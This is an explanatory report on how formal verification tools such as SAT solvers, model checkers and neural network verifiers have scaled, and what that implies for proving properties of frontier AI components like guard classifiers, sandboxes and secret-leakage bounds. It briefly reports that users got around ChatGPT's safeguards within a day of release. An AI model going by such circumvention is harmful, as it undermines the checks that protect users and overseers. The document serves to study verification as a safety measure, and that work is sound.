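# How formal verification tools have scaled, and what that implies for verifying AI

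## What verification tools do and how their reach is measured

Formal verification is the practice of proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement for every input it may receive, or for every way it may behave. The system can be a computer program, a circuit, the controller of a machine or a neural network. Software tools do much of the proving, and since the early 1990s they have become able to handle far larger problems. The question is whether those gains in problem size can help predict when engineers could formally verify parts of a frontier AI system, meaning a system that runs one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Both "size" and "parts" can mean several things in this question.

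### Proof and testing

A routine that returns the absolute value of a 32-bit whole number leaves positive numbers alone and flips the sign of negative ones. The requirement is that the result is never negative. Thirty-two bits hold the numbers from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, so the lowest number has no positive counterpart. Flipping its sign overflows and gives back the same negative number. The routine fails on only this one of its 4,294,967,296 possible inputs, and a tester who tries a million random inputs has about one chance in 4,300 of finding the error.

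A verification tool treats the input as an unknown. It combines the routine and the negation of the requirement into one formula and looks for an input that makes the formula true. Here it finds −2,147,483,648. If the programmer then makes the routine stop with an error on that input, the tool derives a contradiction from the new formula. This proves that none of the 4.3 billion possible inputs gives a negative result, without running the routine on any of them.

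Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023) define the problem for neural networks in the same form in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*. Given a network N, a condition φ on its inputs and a condition ψ on its outputs, the tool must either prove that N(x) satisfies ψ for every x that satisfies φ, or produce an x for which this fails. If an attack searches for such an x and finds none, one may still exist.

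Developers of frontier models rely mostly on searches of this kind. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that they should supply mathematical guarantees instead. It cites the example of ChatGPT, which evaluators examined for months, but whose safeguards users got around within a day of its release.

A system's specification states precisely what the system must or must not do, and a proof covers nothing beyond it. The specification above requires only that the result not be negative, so a routine that always returned zero would pass. A more complete specification is easy to write for arithmetic but much harder for perception, because nobody has a formula that separates every image containing a pedestrian from all other images.

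A tool is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if it always reaches a yes or no answer, given enough time. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares thirteen neural network verifiers, including both incomplete and unsound tools. SuperSimple computes bounds on a network's output and answers "unknown" when they are too loose, so it is incomplete. SobolBox estimates the extreme outputs from samples, and its developer describes the resulting "proved" answers as "high-confidence but unsound".

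A program that implements a sound method can also have bugs. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer in the main track that the organisers marked as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. Competitions for older kinds of tool guard against this by requiring evidence. Under the rules listed in *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025), a Boolean formula solver's claim that no solution exists counts only if a separate program can check the proof in time. Hardware verification tools must now supply certificates too, and Froleyks, Yu and colleagues found in *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition* that checking them added very little work. For neural networks, Ladner and colleagues still list compulsory proofs as a longer-term goal.

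### Four families of tools

A SAT solver decides whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a Boolean formula makes the whole formula true. Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues (2023), in *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*, give a small example:

(x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₃)

The symbols ∨, ∧ and ¬ mean "or", "and" and "not", and each bracket is a clause. Making x₁ and x₂ true and x₃ false satisfies all four clauses. A typical solver guesses a variable's value, works out which other values the guess forces, and backtracks when a clause can no longer be true. In verification, the formula usually describes a violation of the specification, so "unsatisfiable" means no such violation exists. An SMT solver extends a SAT solver with theories such as arithmetic, arrays and bit-vectors (rows of bits like the 32-bit number above), so an engineer can write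 x + y > 10 without encoding it in Boolean variables.

Model checkers analyze systems that change step by step, such as a circuit that updates its memory at every clock tick. They determine whether any reachable state or run of the system violates the specification, for example whether a traffic-light controller can ever show green in both directions. One widely used variant, bounded model checking, unrolls the system for a fixed number of steps and passes the resulting formula to a SAT solver. If the solver finds the formula unsatisfiable, no violation occurs within those steps. A violation could still occur later, so a full proof needs more, such as a condition that holds at the start, remains true after every possible step and rules out the violation.

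Controller synthesis starts before there is a controller to check. The engineer supplies a specification and a mathematical model of a machine, such as how a drone responds to its motors in winds up to a certain strength, and the tool computes a controller guaranteed to meet the specification. A common method divides the space of possible states into cells and deletes the unsafe ones. It then deletes every cell from which no control action is sure to lead to a remaining cell, and repeats this step until there are no more cells to delete. A controller that only takes actions sure to lead to remaining cells is safe, as long as the real wind stays within the range the model covers.

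A neural network verifier proves or refutes a property of a trained network over a whole set of inputs. Suppose a toy network computes y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x) for x between −1 and 1, and the specification is y ≤ 1.5. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so the tool bounds their sum between 0 and 2, which is too loose to prove or refute the specification. Calculating ranges through a network this way is the simplest form of bound propagation. The tool then splits the input range at zero. On each side of the split, one term is zero and the other is at most 1, so y is at most 1 and the specification holds. Splitting a problem when the bounds are inconclusive, then bounding each piece again, is called branch and bound. Ladner and colleagues report that the best tools of 2026 combine bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors.

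These tools most often check image classifiers for local robustness. A network is locally robust at an image x with the correct label t if it outputs t for every image whose pixel values each differ from those of x by at most a small number ε. This property can be stated without the missing definition of a pedestrian, but it covers only images close to particular examples.

### Units of size

Each family reports size in its own units, and two problems of the same size can differ greatly in difficulty.

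| Tool family | Usual unit of size | Why problems of equal size differ |
|---|---|---|
| SAT and SMT solvers | Variables and clauses | In some formulas a few guesses force nearly all other values; in others the solver has to search |
| Model checkers | States or latches for circuits, lines of code for programs | One multiplier or one loop can cost more than thousands of simpler parts |
| Controller synthesis | State variables, such as position, speed and angle | Finer cells and more complicated dynamics raise the cost |
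| Neural network verifiers | Parameters, and effective input dimension | Layer type, training method and the width of the input ranges all matter |

A latch is a memory element that holds one bit, so a circuit with n latches has up to 2ⁿ states. A rise from a million states to a trillion is therefore a millionfold gain when measured in states, but only a doubling in latches, from about 20 to 40. Effective input dimension is the number of input values that can vary in a given problem. A network may take thousands of inputs while the specification fixes all but a few.

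The size of problem a tool can solve depends on its time and memory limits. The Hardware Model Checking Competition, or HWMCC (2025), gives each tool a 16-core machine, 120 GB of memory and one hour per problem. The 2026 neural network verification competition allowed 20 seconds per problem on one set and several minutes on others. The useful measure is therefore tractable problem size, which is the size of the largest problem, in a stated unit, that a tool solves within stated limits.

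Even then, a larger number need not mean a harder problem. The biggest network in the 2026 competition, an image classifier called VGGNet16, has 138 million parameters. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled all 18 problems about it. The same tool settled only 123 of 200 problems about two small vision transformers with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, roughly two thousand times fewer. (Transformers are also the architecture behind large language models.)

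The two sets differ in more than parameter count. Some of the VGGNet16 problems vary a single pixel and others vary all 150,528 input values, while the transformer problems vary all 3,072 of theirs. Transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound than the max(0, x) of the toy example. Tools had an average of twenty minutes for each VGGNet16 problem and 100 seconds for each transformer problem. The people who proposed the transformer set had already removed every image that simple bound propagation could easily handle. The comparison rules out parameter count as a stand-in for difficulty, but because of these other differences it doesn't show how much harder transformers are to verify.

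Another tool, ACT, reported all 200 transformer properties as proved. However, the proposers had also removed images for which they could find a counterexample, and they warn that the set may therefore fail to expose unsound answers. In a different set of 72 problems, 8 of the properties were false. ACT correctly refuted one of these and was penalized on the other seven.

SAT solvers show the same pattern. Järvisalo, Matsliah and colleagues observe in *Relating Proof Complexity Measures and Practical Hardness of SAT* that solvers can handle formulas with millions of variables but cannot solve some formulas with a few hundred.

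### Which part of an AI system

"Verifying a frontier AI system" can refer to quite different objects.

- The full weights, meaning all the numbers that training has fixed. A specification would have to cover what the whole model writes or does in response to any prompt.
- One layer, or one circuit in the sense that researchers who study the insides of networks use: a small group of components that together carry out an identifiable task. A proof about the fragment says little about the whole model unless someone also proves how the rest of the network uses it.
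- A small guard classifier that screens what goes into or comes out of a larger model.
- The inference software, which loads the weights and computes the outputs, and the sandbox, which confines any programs the model runs. These are ordinary code, and a requirement such as "never writes outside its own memory" has an exact meaning.
- The operating system underneath, whose job includes keeping programs apart.
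- The design of the chip. A proof that its multiplier is correct holds whatever the weights happen to be.
- Code that the AI writes. Every new program needs its own specification and its own proof, so the cost per program may matter more than the size of the largest program anyone has verified.

The answer may well differ from one item to the next. The long record of SAT solvers and model checkers is directly relevant to chips and conventional software, which engineers built these tools to verify. The closest record for the weights is that of neural network verifiers, which is much shorter. A proof about one part also doesn't cover the others. For example, a verified sandbox would limit what a model's programs can access, but it wouldn't stop the model from giving a user dangerous advice.

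The guard classifier is the only neural component on the list that existing tools can already handle whole, at least when it is small. In a set called safeNLP, which Ladner and colleagues include, a language model turns each sentence into a vector of 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters sorts the vectors into two classes. One of the set's two classifiers must recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. For each sentence, the set's proposers generated rewordings, drew the smallest box around their vectors, and required the network to classify every point in the box correctly.

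Two tools settled all 1,080 problems. They proved 418 properties and found counterexamples to the other 662, so the verifiers often succeeded by showing that a classifier failed. The 418 proofs apply only to boxes of vectors. They do not cover the language model that produces the vectors, and a rewording that nobody generated may have a vector outside the box.

### Kinds of evidence

Complexity theory has theorems about how running time grows with problem size, but many concern the hardest problems of each size, which engineers may rarely meet. Controlled re-runs test old and new tools on the same problems. Fichte and colleagues describe the Time Leap Challenge, in which researchers compared 20-year-old SAT solvers on new computers with modern solvers on 20-year-old computers. The result of such a comparison depends on which problems the researchers choose.

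Competition archives cover long periods. Codel and colleagues trace the SAT competitions back to 1992, and *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025 (13th Edition)* (Preiner, Froleyks and Biere, 2025) lists thirteen editions since 2007. The archives' main weakness is that the problems change from year to year and developers tune their tools to them, which is why Brix and colleagues found it hard to track progress across the first three neural network verification competitions. The main software verification competition keeps adding problems. It had 30,300 tasks in C in 2024 and more in 2025, according to *Improvements in Software Verification and Witness Validation* (2025).

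A single demonstration, such as a proof about one unusually large network, shows that such a result is possible, but the researchers chose the problem and may not report the ones they couldn't solve. Records of human effort count the person-years behind a finished proof, but they come from a few projects that differ in what they counted as work. Expert forecasts can address frontier AI directly, unlike the performance records, but they rest on judgements that nobody can check until the forecast date.

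## What complexity theory predicts about growth in problem size

Complexity theory classifies tasks by how the time or memory they need grows with the problem size, n, usually in the worst case. A task takes polynomial time if some algorithm always finishes in a number of steps no greater than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. The class P contains all such tasks. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for the central task of any of the four tool families, and for one form of synthesis, researchers have proved that none exists.

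### The worst case for each family

SAT belongs to NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check even if they are hard to find. In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that it is NP-complete, meaning that every problem in NP translates into a Boolean formula in polynomial time, so a polynomial-time SAT solver would solve them all. Most researchers believe no such solver exists. The exponential time hypothesis is the stronger conjecture that SAT needs exponential time in the worst case. *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* (Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh, 2026) starts from this hypothesis.

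One satisfying assignment is enough to show that a bug exists, but a proof that no satisfying assignment exists may be exponentially long. Problems of this second kind form the class co-NP.

Model checkers face a harder task. In 1985 A. Prasad Sistla and Edmund Clarke proved that checking a system against a requirement in linear temporal logic is PSPACE-complete. This logic expresses requirements about order in time, such as "every request is eventually granted". PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Even deciding whether a circuit can reach a bad state is PSPACE-complete. A counter with only 64 latches that raises an alarm at its highest value needs about 2⁶⁴ steps to get there, or 585 years at a billion steps per second. Engineers use the term "state explosion" for this exponential growth in the number of states.

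Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved in 1989 that synthesis from linear temporal logic is 2EXPTIME-complete. The time can grow roughly as 2 to the power 2ⁿ, where n is the length of the specification. That is 4.3 billion steps at n = 5 and about 18 billion billion at n = 6. The tool has to prepare the controller for every possible sequence of events. Translating the specification into a state machine can cause one exponential increase in size, and removing the machine's ambiguous choices can cause another. Cell-based synthesis avoids this by handling simpler requirements, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

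For neural networks, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued that verification is NP-complete when the network is built from max(0, x), an operation known as ReLU. They translated 3-SAT, the version of SAT with three variables or negated variables per clause, into a network. For the clause x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃, the network computes

1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃)

For each clause, the network computes a value that is 1 if at least one of the clause's three inputs is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. A negated variable enters as 1 − x. The network then adds up the values for all m clauses, so with variables set to 0 or 1, the output reaches m exactly when the assignment satisfies the whole formula. A verifier that can decide whether the output stays below m for all such assignments can therefore decide 3-SAT.

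Real inputs can also take values between 0 and 1. Setting every input to 0.5 makes all eight possible clauses on three variables count as satisfied, even though no true/false assignment satisfies them all. To exclude such inputs, Katz and colleagues added a component that computes max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) for a small ε, and required the result to lie between 0 and ε. But at x = 0.5 the result is 0, which passes. Requiring the result to equal ε would work, because only x = 0 and x = 1 achieve that. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, repaired flaws in both halves of the original proof and confirmed that the problem is NP-complete.

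They also showed that the problem stays NP-hard with a single hidden layer and a single output. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) proved NP-completeness for networks with one input and only four neurons per layer. They pack all the true/false values into a single number, written in base 4 with the digits 1 and 3, and successive layers read off the digits. So the problem can be hard for a deep network even when the effective input dimension is one. Even approximating the lowest output to within a certain constant is NP-hard. With one neuron per layer, however, the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

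Branch and bound can therefore take exponential time, while bound propagation alone takes polynomial time but is incomplete. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes the exact complexity class for smooth alternatives to ReLU, such as GELU, as an open question.

The complexity results that AI helped to prove in 2026 do not move any of these tasks into an easier class. Moving SAT or ReLU verification into P would require a proof that P equals NP, which none of these results provides. New theorems about the difficulty of approximation also concern the worst case, so they don't predict how long a tool will take on a particular circuit.

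### Converting a speed-up into problem size

Suppose a tool's running time is proportional to 2^(cn), where c is a constant. If the tool becomes s times faster, it can solve a problem of some larger size m in the time it used to need for size n. Then 2^(cm) = s · 2^(cn), and taking logarithms gives

m = n + log₂(s)/c

If the time is instead proportional to nᵏ, then mᵏ = s · nᵏ, and

m = n · s^(1/k)

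When running time grows as 2ⁿ, making a tool s times faster adds log₂(s) to the problem size it can handle, so a 1,000-fold speed-up adds about 10. When running time is polynomial, the speed-up multiplies the size instead. The table starts from a tool that can handle size 50.

| Running time grows as | Effect of a 1,000-fold speed-up | Size after one | Size after two |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | × 1,000 | 50,000 | 50,000,000 |
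| n² | × 31.6 | 1,581 | 50,000 |
| n³ | × 10 | 500 | 5,000 |
| 2^(0.01n) | + 997 | 1,047 | 2,043 |
| 2^(0.1n) | + 100 | 150 | 249 |
| 2ⁿ | + 10 | 60 | 70 |

After the first speed-up, the tool with running time 2^(0.01n) can handle larger problems than the one with running time n³, but after the second, the n³ tool does. A short record of progress can therefore make slow exponential growth look polynomial, and extrapolating from it would then greatly overestimate the problem sizes the tool will reach. For synthesis at the double-exponential worst case, a thousandfold speed-up raises the feasible specification length from 5 to about 5.4, which is no gain because lengths are whole numbers.

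Both formulas assume that the whole computation speeds up by the same factor, as it roughly does on a faster processor. A better algorithm can also lower c or k. Halving c doubles the size a tool can reach within a fixed time, however large that size already is. This is one reason to separate hardware gains from software gains when interpreting the historical record.

### Why industrial problems are often easier

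*Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured which row of the table applies to real problems in SAT solving. The study took 766 systems from the hardware model checking competition's collection, unrolled each one for every number of steps from 1 to 100, and ran a modern solver on the resulting 76,600 formulas. Solving time grew linearly with the number of steps for 333 systems, faster than linearly but polynomially for 268, and exponentially for 148. The remaining 17 fitted none of these categories.

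About a fifth of these industrial problems showed exponential growth. The study measures growth in the number of steps, not in the size of the circuit, and over a range of 100 steps, slow exponential growth can look polynomial. The experiments also ran with several of the solver's usual simplifications switched off, which may have made some problems look harder than they are in practice.

Researchers have spent decades looking for the structure that makes so many formulas easy. Any explanation has to account for how solvers behave, and nearly all modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). When a series of guesses leads to a contradiction, a CDCL solver identifies the combination of guesses that caused it and adds a clause that rules out that combination for the rest of the search.

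One popular explanation is the backdoor, a small set of variables that leave an easy formula once their values are fixed. With 20 such variables, a solver would have at most about a million easy formulas to check, however large the original was. This explanation has strong theoretical support but weak evidence from industry. *Solving SAT via Treewidth Backdoors in Linear Time* (2026) describes how a solver that knows a suitable backdoor of fixed size needs only linear time. (Treewidth measures how far a formula's network of connections is from being a tree.) However, the empirical studies that Singh and colleagues review suggest that industrial formulas often have large backdoors, and that backdoor size is only weakly related to solving time.

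Treewidth alone doesn't explain the results either. An unrolled circuit is a long chain of similar copies, so an algorithm based on treewidth would scale linearly with the number of steps on all 766 systems. The solver's times didn't grow linearly on all of them.

Modularity has better empirical support. In a highly modular formula, the variables fall into groups with few clauses connecting them. *Community Structure in Industrial SAT Instances* (2016) found that most industrial formulas are highly modular and random ones are not. *On the Hierarchical Community Structure of Practical Boolean Formulas* (Li, Chung and colleagues, 2021) found that measures of how groups nest within groups correlate strongly with solving time. But *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* (2016) proved that solving highly modular formulas is still NP-hard in general, and Zhang and colleagues found high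 modularity in both their linear and their exponential systems. Modularity may help distinguish industrial formulas from random ones, but it doesn't predict which industrial formulas will scale well.

The best-supported explanation at present is the "proofdoor" of Singh and colleagues. On this account, a solver works through a formula chunk by chunk and carries forward only a summary of what it has learned. They proved that if the summaries are small and the chunks are simple enough, an unsatisfiable formula has a polynomial-length proof, which an idealised solver can find efficiently. Formulas stating that floating-point addition gives the same result in either order meet these conditions.

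Zhang and colleagues then looked for proofdoors in solver runs. On the systems that scaled linearly, the solver usually built small summaries step by step. On those that scaled exponentially, the sampled summaries also grew exponentially. When they scrambled the easy formulas, so that the solver took the same logical content in a worse order, the summaries became larger and the solver slowed down. This suggests that the link between summary size and solving time is more than a coincidence. The two papers share an author, though, and measuring the summaries requires in-depth analysis of a formula, so it isn't yet an easy way to forecast how an unseen problem will scale.

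### Structure in trained networks

A ReLU acts as a linear function if its input stays positive, or stays negative, for every network input being considered, so the verifier need not split on it. Only the other ReLUs add to the exponential running time, and Sälzer and Lange showed that verification takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is bounded.

Katz and colleagues found signs of this in 45 networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLUs, so checking it could in principle require 2³⁰⁰ cases. In practice, splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest. Their tool proved one property for 41 of the networks using about 1.5 million splits, or about 37,000 per network on average. It ran out of time on the other four.

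The benefit shrank as the input region grew. At one test point, proving local robustness took 6 seconds when each input could change by 0.01 and 14,560 seconds when it could change by 0.1. Verifying a language model may be much harder, since a requirement on everything it may be asked covers far more than the neighbourhood of one input. We also have less reason to expect helpful structure in a trained network than in a circuit, because engineers design circuits in modules that they can understand and test separately, whereas ordinary training only rewards the network's outputs. These results show that trained networks have exploitable structure, at least in small regions, but they don't show that large models have it too.

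### Limits claimed for AI

Some theorems appear to rule out verifying transformers altogether. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) proves that, for a class of transformers common in theoretical work, it is undecidable whether some input text makes a given transformer answer "yes", meaning that no algorithm gives the correct answer in every case. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proves the same for very simple transformers with two attention layers, the layers that combine information from different positions in the text. Such a transformer can test whether the counts of different words in a text satisfy a polynomial equation. Deciding whether it answers "yes" to some text is then equivalent to deciding whether the equation has a whole-number solution, and mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can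 do this for all equations.

Models that write out intermediate reasoning are at least as difficult to verify. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proved that these transformers can carry out any computation if there is no limit on how much they write. No algorithm can then decide in general whether such a model will ever produce a particular word.

These results rule out a tool that is automatic, sound and complete for every transformer in the class, but they still allow a proof about one particular model or a sound, incomplete tool. Verifying ordinary programs has the same limitation, because no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will stop, yet engineers still verify programs.

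The proofs also rely on texts of unlimited length, while a deployed model has a maximum. Such a limit makes the question decidable, but it can still be very hard. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange show that it is NP-complete if the problem size grows in step with the maximum length. Fixed-width numbers, which real hardware uses, can also make the question decidable without a length limit, but answering it can still require exponential memory. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves that the problem is EXPSPACE-complete for one simplified type of transformer with fixed precision. A small transformer of this type can count so high that the shortest text it accepts is doubly exponential in length.

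*Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) addresses a question closer to deployment, whether any prompt up to a given length can make a language model reveal a secret. Certifying that no such prompt exists is co-NP-complete when the model's output involves no randomness. It takes polynomial time for a restricted design in which layers that cover only short stretches of text are followed by a single attention head that covers all of it. With two layers that cover the whole text, the problem is co-NP-complete again. Language models normally have many such layers, so the polynomial-time result doesn't apply to them.

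*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) argues for a different kind of limit, one that no amount of computing power could remove. The paper encodes an input, the system's output and a policy as one string x, and writes P(x) for the statement that the output complies with the policy. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x. Hasan's theorem is that a sound proof system cannot prove "P(x) and K(x) > n" for any x once n is large enough. Otherwise, a program could search through all proofs until it found a proof of such a statement, then print the x in it. This program would need only a fixed number of bits plus roughly log n bits to specify n, so for large n it would be shorter than n bits, contradicting K(x) > n.

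Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant behaviour of high complexity doesn't follow. The contradiction comes entirely from the claim about K(x), the output's Kolmogorov complexity, and Gregory Chaitin had already shown in 1974 that such claims are unprovable beyond some threshold. A verifier only has to prove P(x), that the output complies with the policy. Suppose the policy is that the output must start with a 0. Half of all possible outputs comply, most of them have high complexity, and a checker can certify every one by reading a single bit. Hasan proposes attaching a proof to each output to get around the limit, but the paper already defines a verifier as something that checks such proofs.

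The limit on black-box checking is sounder, though narrower. A black-box verifier can send prompts to a model and read the answers, but cannot see the weights. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) states that in the worst case such a verifier must try every prompt in the set it is meant to cover. If it skips one, it cannot tell a model that always follows the rule being checked from one that breaks it only on that prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens.

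Without assumptions about the model, queries alone therefore cannot provide a guarantee for all prompts. A tool that reads the weights can reason about many inputs at once, as bound propagation does. Random queries can also support a statistical claim that violations are rare, but rare violations may be the ones that matter. Feng and Stiller tested random checking on 30 cases in which a model leaked a planted secret on at least one of 4,096 prompts. Checking 256 prompts at random would be expected to miss every leak in 41% of the cases. With only 4,096 prompts per case, they could run them all instead.

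## Old and new SAT solvers on the same problems

Old and new SAT solvers are unusually easy to compare under controlled conditions, because the standard file format for formulas dates from 1993 and many solvers from the 1990s still run after some repairs.

### How clause learning works

Early solvers used an algorithm called DPLL, after its inventors Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland. When its guesses lead to a contradiction, it only reverses the latest one. Conflict-driven clause learning, which the solver Grasp introduced in 1996, also records the cause of each contradiction. Take this formula:

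(¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₃ ∨ x₄) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₃ ∨ x₅) ∧ (¬x₄ ∨ ¬x₅) ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₃)

1. The solver decides. It guesses that x₁ is true, which forces nothing, then that x₂ is true, which forces nothing either, then that x₃ is true.
2. It propagates. With x₁ and x₃ true, the first clause can only hold if x₄ is true, and the second only if x₅ is true.
3. It meets a conflict, because the third clause does not allow x₄ and x₅ to be true together.
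4. It learns a clause. Both forced values came from x₁ and x₃, and x₂ played no part, so the solver adds (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₃) to the formula.
5. It jumps back to the point where only x₁ had a value, dropping the guess about x₂ as well. The new clause now forces x₃ to be false, and the fourth clause then forces x₂ to be true. One more guess, x₄ true, forces x₅ to be false, and every clause holds.

A DPLL solver would have kept x₂ true and reversed only x₃. If it later had to try x₂ false, the fourth clause would force x₃ to be true, leading to the same contradiction. In a formula with a million variables, a solver without learned clauses can reach the same contradiction an enormous number of times.

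Learned clauses also serve as a proof when no solution exists. *CaDiCaL 3.0* (Pollitt, Fleury and colleagues, 2026) gives the example (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂). If x₁ is true, the last two clauses contradict each other, so the solver learns that x₁ is false. The first clause then forces x₂ to be true, which violates the second. This conflict doesn't depend on any guess, so the formula is unsatisfiable, and a separate checker can confirm this by replaying the learned clauses in order.

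Later solvers made these steps faster. Chaff (2001) tracked only two entries in each clause and checked the clause only when one of them became false. It also had a fast way to choose the next variable to guess.

The next large gain came from simplifying the formula before the search. The most effective technique is variable elimination, which *30 Years of Faster and Faster SAT Solving* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2024) illustrates with five clauses that contain x:

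(¬x ∨ a) ∧ (¬x ∨ b) ∧ (¬x ∨ c) ∧ (x ∨ ¬a ∨ ¬b) ∧ (x ∨ d)

Combining each clause that contains ¬x with each that contains x, and dropping x from the result, gives six clauses. Two of them, such as (a ∨ ¬a ∨ ¬b), are always true. The other four replace the original five, so the formula no longer contains x. The solver does this only when it does not increase the number of clauses. SatElite, a preprocessor that does this, helped its solver win the 2005 competition by a wide margin. Since 2009, winning solvers have also simplified the formula during the search. The 2023 winner also did the reverse, adding a new variable where this reduced the number of clauses.

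### Twenty years of hardware against twenty years of software

In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran three old and three new solvers on two computers. The old computer had a 467 MHz Pentium III processor from 1999, and the new one, from 2019, had Xeon processors running at 3 GHz. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 MB of memory for each of 200 problems. The table gives the number solved.

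| Solver | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| At least one of these three | 87 | 124 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| At least one of these three | 124 | 198 |

The best new solver on the old computer solved 106 problems, and the best old solver on the new computer solved 93. As groups, the new solvers on the old computer and the old solvers on the new computer each solved 124, counting every problem that at least one solver in the group solved. Fichte and colleagues conclude that better algorithms contributed at least as much as better hardware.

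The two improvements also reinforced each other. The old solvers could handle 87 problems on the old computer. Either improvement alone added 37, while both together added 111. The new solvers may make better use of modern processors, or many of the problems may have been slightly too hard to solve with either improvement alone. We can't tell from the counts which explanation is right.

Whether hardware or solvers improved more depends on which solvers are compared. On a computer twenty years newer, Grasp solved only three more problems, while siege solved 56 more. MapleSat19, the strongest solver on the new computer, solved fewer problems on the old one than siege did on the new one, so comparing only those two would have favoured hardware.

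A side experiment isolates the effect of the algorithm better, because Donald Knuth wrote all the solvers in the same style, without hardware-specific optimizations. On the 2019 computer, his DPLL solver handled 4 problems and his clause-learning solver handled 98. Adding a preprocessor raised these counts to 45 and 104.

Fichte and colleagues did not check whether the solvers' answers were correct. *The SAT Museum* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2023) calls the experiment "bogus" for this reason. On one unsatisfiable problem, zChaff reported a solution within 0.1 seconds without guessing. Biere and colleagues found nine more problems with contradictory answers among the old solvers' results on new hardware. They argue that correcting the errors would widen the software team's lead, which would strengthen the main conclusion, but the exact counts for the old solvers are unreliable.

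### Thirty years of competition winners

For their own experiment, Biere and colleagues collected 24 solvers, mostly competition winners, the oldest from 1992. They repaired the code until no two solvers gave contradictory results, then ran all of them on the same type of 2016 processor with a limit of 5,000 seconds per problem. They wanted to refute a claim by some prominent SAT researchers that there had been no major breakthrough in solvers for almost two decades. The 2024 update added the 2023 competition and a collection of 5,355 problems from earlier competitions.

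| Solver | Year | 2022 problems (of 400) | 2023 problems (of 400) | Collection (of 5,355) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boehm1 | 1992 | 14 | 51 | 831 |
| Grasp | 1997 | 7 | 15 | 795 |
| Chaff | 2001 | 47 | 87 | 1,715 |
| BerkMin | 2003 | 77 | 62 | 2,142 |
| SatElite-GTI | 2005 | 148 | 110 | 2,598 |
| MiniSat | 2008 | 190 | 141 | 3,027 |
| Lingeling | 2014 | 205 | 176 | 3,470 |
| MapleCOMSPS | 2016 | 237 | 181 | 3,570 |
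| MapleSat19 | 2019 | 245 | 203 | 3,703 |
| Kissat | 2020 | 276 | 220 | 3,886 |
| Kissat-MAB | 2021 | 284 | 223 | 3,953 |
| SBVA-CaDiCaL | 2023 | 272 | 285 | 3,906 |

Most yearly gains were small, with a jump every three to five years. The winners of 2016, 2017 and 2018 each solved 237 of the problems from 2022, and the 2020 winner solved 276. Biere and colleagues trace the jumps to preprocessing around 2005, and later to a combination of changes that included local search, which improves a complete assignment by changing a few values at a time. They leave open which techniques matter most.

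Laurent Simon, a co-founder of the modern competitions, had objected that the way organisers now select problems may favour newer solvers, and suggested that the same progress might not appear on the 2011 problems. Biere and colleagues therefore ran the solvers on the 2011 problems separately. The three newest winners again came first, in order of age.

This answers Simon's objection but leaves another. Developers test new ideas on past competition problems, so the newest solvers had an advantage on the 2011 set that the 2011 solvers lacked. The 2022 problems avoid this bias because nobody had seen them when the solvers up to that year were written. Each set is open to one of the two objections, and both show strong progress, so neither bias is likely to explain the whole trend. Biere and colleagues disclose that they all take part in the competition or help run it.

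Bias can still distort a single year's results. SBVA-CaDiCaL solved 53 more of the 2023 problems than the 2022 winner did, but nine fewer of the 2022 problems. Even the 2019 version of CaDiCaL did better on the 2023 problems than the winners of 2020, 2021 and 2022. Biere and colleagues suspect that teams had submitted problems that suited their new techniques.

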